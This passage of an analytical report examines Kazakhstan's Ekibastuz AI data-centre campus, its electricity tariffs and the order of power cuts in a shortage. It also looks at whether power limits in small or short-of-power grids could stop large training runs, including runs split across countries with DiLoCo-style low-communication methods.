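Orda.kz reports that the government is offering tax incentives and electricity at around 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Olzhas Bektenov Holds Meeting on Implementation of the Data Center Valley Project*, from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, confirms that officials approved a preferential tariff but doesn't give the price. At 2.5 cents, electricity for the first phase would cost about $67 million a year. An AI company with the median revenue in the earlier comparison, 94 cents per kilowatt-hour, would spend less than 3% of that revenue on electricity at this price. Doubling the price would raise its total costs by only about 3%.

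Other customers may have to pay the difference. For each kilowatt-hour the campus takes from an existing coal plant, the rest of the country has to import one or get one from a new, more expensive plant. The energy ministry says household tariffs will stay stable because a central buyer spreads such costs across the whole system. Zhakyp Khairushev, managing director of the national chamber of entrepreneurs, told Orda.kz that a large data centre should instead pay for its own connection, network upgrades and backup, so that these costs are not "quietly distributed among other consumers".

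Officials justify the terms by the exports they expect. The AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, says the project could bring in up to $3.1 billion a year. A 1 GW campus running all year would need to earn only 35 cents per kilowatt-hour to reach that figure, barely a third of the median. The 304 MW first phase would need to earn $1.16, near the top of the range for listed companies, so the estimate makes more sense for that phase than for the full gigawatt. Either way, most of the money would go to the companies that own the chips. Kazakhstan's earlier forecast for mining taxes was six times too high, which is a reason to treat this estimate cautiously too.

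Kazakhstan's 70/30 model could make the campus much less of a burden on the grid. An investor who builds or expands a power plant may sell up to 70% of the new capacity directly to large customers, and the remaining 30% goes to the national grid. An investor would have to build about 1,430 MW to supply 1,000 MW this way, which would leave the grid with about 430 MW more than before. One investor is considering a new plant in Ekibastuz under the model, according to the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development (*Kazakhstan Implements the «70/30» Model for Energy Infrastructure Modernization*).

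But the published terms of the campus don't seem to require its companies to use the model. Ireland makes new generation or storage a condition of connecting. Kazakhstan invites investors to build plants but also offers them cheap power from existing ones, so they have little reason to build.

### Who would lose power first in a bad winter

Under zakonpravo.kz's *Article 10. The system operator of the Law on Electric Power Industry*, KEGOC sets how much electricity miners can get in each part of the country, based on the shortages and surpluses it publishes. Power stations may sell directly to miners only in cases the law lists, according to another part of the text on zakonpravo.kz. The large miners' ten-year contracts also allow for cuts, and any of these miners that wants a larger allocation must first show that it has equipment to disconnect its load automatically, under the government's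 July rules.

No published rule seems to set where AI data centres come in the order of power cuts. A law adopted in 2026 makes data centres strategic facilities, which suggests that the government would protect them, but the ministry's account of the law does not mention power cuts. Investors may get 10- to 20-year contracts that oblige them to pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. These contracts protect the power station's income if an investor leaves, but may not protect the investor if KEGOC orders a cut.

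At 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the campus's first phase pays about $180,000 a day for power, too little to stop the government from cutting it off. Its tenants would lose almost $7 million a day at the median revenue. The government's reasons for sparing them would be political. It is promoting the campus abroad, and a long power cut in the first winter would make it very hard to sign tenants for the remaining 720 MW.

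The campus's location may also protect it, because it is in the north, where the coal plants are, while shortages tend to hit the south. Lanshina thinks the data centres may find enough power in the north, leaving less for the south. Power used at Ekibastuz could otherwise go to Almaty, but only when the north–south lines have spare capacity, so switching off the campus wouldn't help the south once they are full. If Kazakhstan builds the stronger lines it needs, cutting the campus's power will become a more useful way to keep southern homes supplied.

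Miners would therefore probably lose power first, as they did in 2022. It is unclear whether the campus would be cut off before or after households in the south. A developer planning a training run of several months would want that order in writing, or its own generators. Khairushev told Orda.kz that a connection to one power station isn't enough and the data centres will need backup capacity and emergency supplies.

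### Other governments that favour AI

Kazakhstan's AI ministry has signed a preliminary agreement with a consortium for another data centre costing up to $1.5 billion, and the timing appears to depend on closing the power deficit, according to Caspian Post's *Does Kazakhstan’s Power-Generating Capacity Match its AI Ambitions?*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Uzbekistan is launching a zone for very large data centres in Karakalpakstan, in the west of the country, and that Tajikistan has created a special zone for AI. Tajikistan has rationed household electricity in many winters, so it may soon face the same choice as Kazakhstan with less power available.

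Malaysia has reportedly decided to refuse data centres that are not for AI. Such a rule would favour AI data centres over others, whereas Denmark's plan puts most data centres at the back of the queue regardless of what they do. It would also be hard to enforce, because a company can run ordinary cloud services in a building it described as an AI project. But it contradicts the idea that a government worried about its resources will turn AI away first.

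Iran, Kosovo, Abkhazia and Ethiopia don't seem to have announced any plan for an AI campus on this scale, but that doesn't show they would refuse one. It may be that no developer has tried to build there. American sanctions keep Iran from buying the best chips legally, few companies would put billions of dollars into Abkhazia, which most of the world doesn't recognise, and Kosovo's whole grid is small. Of the four places whose crackdowns started the argument, only Kazakhstan has had to decide whether to allow such a campus.

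### Choosing between loads

The fourth premise needs revising. Kazakhstan's government restricted mining for domestic reasons, but it responded to the shortage by choosing which electricity users to favor, not by opposing energy-intensive computing in general. In 2021 it put households and factories ahead of miners, and in 2026 it offered an AI campus some of the cheapest power in the country while it was still importing electricity. Neither developers nor governments that want to regulate large training runs can assume that a country short of power will turn AI developers away.

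Kazakhstan has also offered its largest miners 300 MW for ten years, about as much as the first phase of the campus would use, and it lets miners use the 70/30 model too. Together, the first phase and the miners' 300 MW would use 5.3 TWh a year, three and a half times the 2025 shortfall. The government seems to prefer customers that are large, easy to meter and tied to the state. The state is a partner in the campus through Kazakhtelecom and takes a share of the large miners' coins, while the small farms that lost power in 2021 had nothing comparable to offer.

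Kazakhstan's willingness to invite AI companies in despite a shortage is weak evidence that it will keep supplying them. It also welcomed miners, hoping for new revenue, but cut off their supply within about two years of legalising the business. AI is now at the stage mining had reached in 2020, with generous promises and no bad winter so far. The government has not yet had to keep AI companies running while homes had no power.

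Public anger could change the government's mind, although there is little sign of any so far. Yekaterina Sannikova, who lives in the regional capital, Pavlodar, told The Times of Central Asia that she could find nothing about the project's use of water and electricity. The government had published no environmental assessment by August. People in the south, who have most to lose in a shortage, live more than a thousand kilometres away and may never connect a power cut with a data centre in Ekibastuz. In 2021, by contrast, miners were scattered through the south, and ministers blamed them for the shortages. Ministers would find it much harder to blame a project they promoted themselves.

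## Whether limits would come in time and bind on a split training run

Kazakhstan's miners had about eight months between the rush of machines from China and the complete cut-off of their power. A large training run takes about three months, so even a host country that turns against AI might act too late to stop a particular run. If the developer can spread the run over several countries, power shortages may limit only the size of each site. Both possibilities weaken the second premise, that the load outgrows the grid, and the fifth, that a restriction takes hold.

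### How much power the largest runs need

The largest training run up to August 2026 drew more than 100 MW, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart based on Epoch AI's estimates. Those estimates cover only some models, so the chart may leave out a larger run.

The biggest AI sites draw far more than that. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing equipment at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW. With a fifth more for cooling and other overheads, the site would draw about 1,240 MW at full power. But a site this large can do many jobs at once, and Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs, so a country that hosted only the final run would need to supply much less power.

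Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest training runs will draw 4,000 to 16,000 MW in 2030. That may be too high, because training power was doubling every year as of 2025. At that pace, if the largest run drew 100 MW in August 2026, the largest in August 2030 would draw 1,600 MW. The table uses 4,000 MW, the bottom of the forecast range.

| Grid | Demand | 100 MW run | Site like New Carlisle | 4,000 MW run |
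|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abkhazia | about 400 MW (winter average) | 25% | 310% | 1,000% |
| Kosovo | 1,200 MW (peak, 2021) | 8% | 103% | 333% |
| Kazakhstan | 17,724 MW (peak, 2025) | 0.6% | 7% | 23% |
| Iran | over 70,000 MW (peak, 2025) | 0.1% | under 2% | under 6% |

Abkhazia and Kosovo could not supply a site like New Carlisle from their present grids. Even a 100 MW run would be too much for Abkhazia in winter, and Kosovo would need imports or a new power station to support one. Kazakhstan and Iran have grids large enough for any of today's sites, though both are short of power.

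Small grids could still host a run that produces a capable model. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10,000 MW cluster that performs 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days. At the same efficiency, 10^26 operations would take 100 days at 20 MW, or 20 days at 100 MW. Older chips would need more power.

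Anthropic's strongest models may have used more computation than that. A commenter on the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) uses a guess of 3 × 10^26 operations for Claude Fable 5, which would take 60 MW for 100 days. But a 20 MW run would use only about 5% of Abkhazia's winter load and less than 2% of Kosovo's peak. Grid size therefore rules out the most power-hungry runs in these places, but not every run a regulator might care about.

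### Could a run finish before the backlash?

Epoch AI's example training run lasts 100 days, and *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, also from Epoch AI, assumes a maximum of three months. The table compares these durations with how quickly Kazakhstan acted and how long an AI site takes to build.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| China's ban to Kazakhstan's first cuts to miners, May to September 2021 | about 4 months |
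| China's ban to the complete cut-off, May 2021 to January 2022 | about 8 months |
| A large training run | about 3 months |
| Building a large AI site | typically 12 to 18 months |

A 100-day run that began in Kazakhstan on 1 June 2021 would have ended in early September, around the time of the first cuts. A second run could have ended in mid-December, before the complete cut-off, if the site had escaped the autumn rationing. Kazakhstan's mining boom had been building since at least 2019, and other hosts took longer to act. Ethiopia, for example, made its deepest cuts about four years after it legalised mining. A run could also fit between seasonal shortages, such as Abkhazia's in winter.

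But finishing one run wouldn't pay for the site. At the median revenue in the earlier comparison, a 100 MW site would earn about $226 million in 100 days, roughly 6% of what it cost to build. A developer who expected to lose power soon afterwards would build one only if it valued that one model very highly. Renting chips in an existing data centre would avoid the construction cost and the wait. If other customers had been using those chips before, renting them might also add little to the grid's load, so the host would have little reason to close the site because of a shortage.

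A new site takes long enough to build that the host government has time to act before it opens. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Epoch AI used construction progress and permit filings to forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would open its first phase in March 2026 and be complete by September 2027. A government could allow the first phase of a site like this and still refuse power for the rest.

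Construction delays can give the host even more time. Axios reported that more than a quarter of the 110 data centre projects due to open in 2025 were late, and that up to half of those due in 2026 could be late too. If a developer in Kazakhstan had started building when the miners arrived in May 2021, the site would have opened in May 2022 at the earliest, four months after the miners lost all their power.

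Advance notice helps only if the government wants to use it. Ireland and Denmark used it to refuse new connections, while Kazakhstan is promoting its AI campus. A grid operator that waits for a shortage will probably be too late to stop the first training run at a new site, but it could still stop later ones. That matters to a developer who plans to train a new model every year.

### How separate sites train one model

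Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The usual way to divide this work among sites is data parallelism, in which each site has a copy of the model, processes part of each batch of data, and calculates how every parameter should change. The sites combine their results before any of them starts the next step, so a slow connection delays them all.

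Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, in 2023. It adapts ideas from federated learning, a way of training on data that stays on many people's devices, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026). It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps.
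3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. They apply the average to the copy they started with, and begin the next round from the result.

With M sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (old parameters − new parameters).

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites training separately move it to 0.90 and 0.80. The average decrease is 0.15, so the simplest version of the method sets the parameter to 0.85. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the new one. Adding momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

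If the sites exchange results every 500 steps instead of after each one, they need 500 times less communication. In the original experiments, quality fell only slightly at that interval, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Longer intervals lower quality because the sites' copies of the model drift apart. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) trained a small language model at two sites and measured its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text, where lower is better. Ordinary training gave a perplexity of 34.13. Exchanging results every 128 steps gave 35.35 and took 94 gigabytes of traffic. Exchanging them every 512 steps took a quarter of that traffic, but perplexity rose to 36.37.

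Later methods also make each exchange smaller. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits each, which made each update more than 146 times smaller. Participants saved what they left out and added it to later rounds.

Another improvement removes the need to wait for every site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more data. A site that loses power misses some rounds, then catches up when it returns.

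Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to split across sites. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Sites can produce answers using a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't need constant updates. Epoch AI reports that in INTELLECT-2, a run by the startup Prime Intellect, the machines producing answers used four times as much computing as those adjusting the model.

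### The largest demonstrations so far

Kryś and colleagues distinguish large companies that train across their own data centres from groups that pool computers over the internet. The first two runs in the table use pooled computers.

| Run | Parameters | Where the computing was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of chips, over the internet | Chips were training 82% of the time |
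| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups of chips at a time, over the internet | Chips were training 94.5% of the time |
| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States | More than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |
| Google, 2026 | Up to 9 billion | Eight separate groups of chips | Test scores close to those from ordinary training |

Covenant-72B trained for 20 minutes at a time, and each exchange took only 70 seconds. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, a Meta model trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much data. It did worse than Llama 2 70B on some other tests. These results are good for a run over ordinary internet connections, but Llama 2 dates from 2023.

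Covenant-72B was also a small run by current standards. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text), so training 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a two-hundredth of 10^26. If each of its 20 groups had eight chips, the minimum, and each chip drew 2 kilowatts, the whole run drew about 0.3 megawatts.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the computing behind such internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B used only about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, released some 15 months earlier. That is closer to fivefold a year, a rate at which the gap wouldn't shrink. Epoch AI thought today's networks might grow by 30 to 3,000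 times, but didn't expect them to match the leading companies this decade.

Large companies already have enough chips, so their main technical question is how far apart the sites can be. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Google's 12-billion-parameter run needed connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) says existing links between data centres can roughly provide. No published run using low-communication training comes near 100 MW.

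### One site of 500 MW or ten of 50 MW

Suppose a developer wants to use 500 MW for 100 days. At Epoch AI's assumed efficiency, that would provide 2.5 × 10^27 operations, 25 times the 10^26 that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below. The developer could build one site or split the run among ten 50 MW sites, each on a separate copy of the 1,000 MW model grid, which has 50 MW to spare.

| | One site | Ten sites |
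|---|---|---|
| Shortfall on the coldest evening | 450 MW | None, if everything works |
| Smallest grid that can host a site with 5% of its capacity | 10,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 100 to 157 days |
| Connection needed for each site | None to other sites | About 3 gigabits per second |
| Delay if a host cuts the power for good on day 50 | Until the developer finds another site | About 6 days or more |

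The ten sites would be on separate grids, unlike Microsoft's three Dutch towers, which share one. A load too large for any small grid would become ten smaller loads that each host grid might just manage. Each host would use up its whole margin, though, so a single power station failure on the coldest evening could still cause power cuts. With the same 5% margin, Kosovo could supply a 50 MW site but Abkhazia could not, and neither can count on any margin in a bad winter.

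The efficiency loss from splitting a run is uncertain. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing, so the run needed 1.5 times as much to get the same result. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, ten sites would need 1.57 times as much, and the run would take 157 days, longer than Kazakhstan took to make its first cuts. On models of up to 9 billion parameters, Google's newer method matched ordinary training with eight groups, which would mean no extra time. Frontier models are much larger, and the result may not carry over to them.

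Other losses could show up during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most studies had checked only how well the raw model predicts text. Douillard, Rush and colleagues have since reported that their method doesn't harm later training.

The connection speed the sites need depends on the size of the model and how often they exchange updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, an update with eight bits per parameter is one terabyte. If a step takes five seconds and the sites exchange updates every 500 steps, each site has about 42 minutes to send its update, which requires 3.2 gigabits per second. Exchanging updates after every step would require 1,600 gigabits per second. The lower figure assumes that the 500-step interval, which was tested on much smaller models, also works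 at this size.

A developer who didn't want to risk a worse model could instead lay private fibre to keep the sites synchronised. Epoch AI estimated that a 4,800 km network linking 23 American sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. A cable linking sites in ten countries would also need permission from every country it crossed.

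Ten sites need ten grid connections, cooling systems and teams of skilled staff, but they don't all need the same chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips, the slowest of which ran 18% behind the fastest. When every group of chips waited for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With the newer method, they did so all the time, and the model's test scores were about the same.

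### When one of the ten loses power

If a 100-day run is split across ten hosts and one disconnects for good on day 50, the other nine can finish in about 56 more days instead of 50. Even if five hosts disconnected that day, the run would take only 50 days longer, provided the remaining sites could keep training without them. Google's researchers have tested the loss of entire groups of chips, but those chips later rejoined the run.

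Splitting a run across sites makes a small interruption more likely but a complete stop much less likely. Suppose each host has a 10% chance of closing its site during the run, independently of the others. A run at a single site then has a 10% chance of stopping completely. With ten sites, the chance that at least one closes is about 65%, but the chance that five or more do is less than 0.2%. The closures may not be independent, because neighbouring countries can suffer the same drought, or a blackout like the one that hit three Central Asian countries in January 2022.

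A split run can also respond to peaks in demand more like a mine does. If one of its ten 50 MW sites switches off for six hours, the other nine carry on and the run loses 2.5% of that day's training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a daily cycle in which four groups of chips were always available and up to twelve more came and went. The run finished in 62% of the time the four groups alone would have taken, with little change in quality, though the model had only 2 billion parameters. A host could therefore cut a site's power on the coldest evenings without doing much harm to the run, which gives it less reason to close the site altogether but also makes the site an easier customer to cut off first.

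Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses of up to about a gigawatt, and to split runs mainly when they can't get enough power in one place. Splitting a run adds connections that can fail, and engineers have to coordinate the sites and save the model's progress across all of them. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* warns that even DiLoCo's occasional exchanges use a lot of bandwidth and work less well when a site is slow or briefly fails. Future training methods may also need more communication, which would favour developers who can train at a single site.

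A developer trying to avoid regulation may find the politics harder than the engineering. Google's four regions were all in the United States, under one set of national rules. To use ten sites in ten countries, a developer would need ten governments willing to allow the chips in, supply the power and leave it alone. A power limit in one of those countries would do little to stop the run, but each added country has a government that could regulate the model itself.
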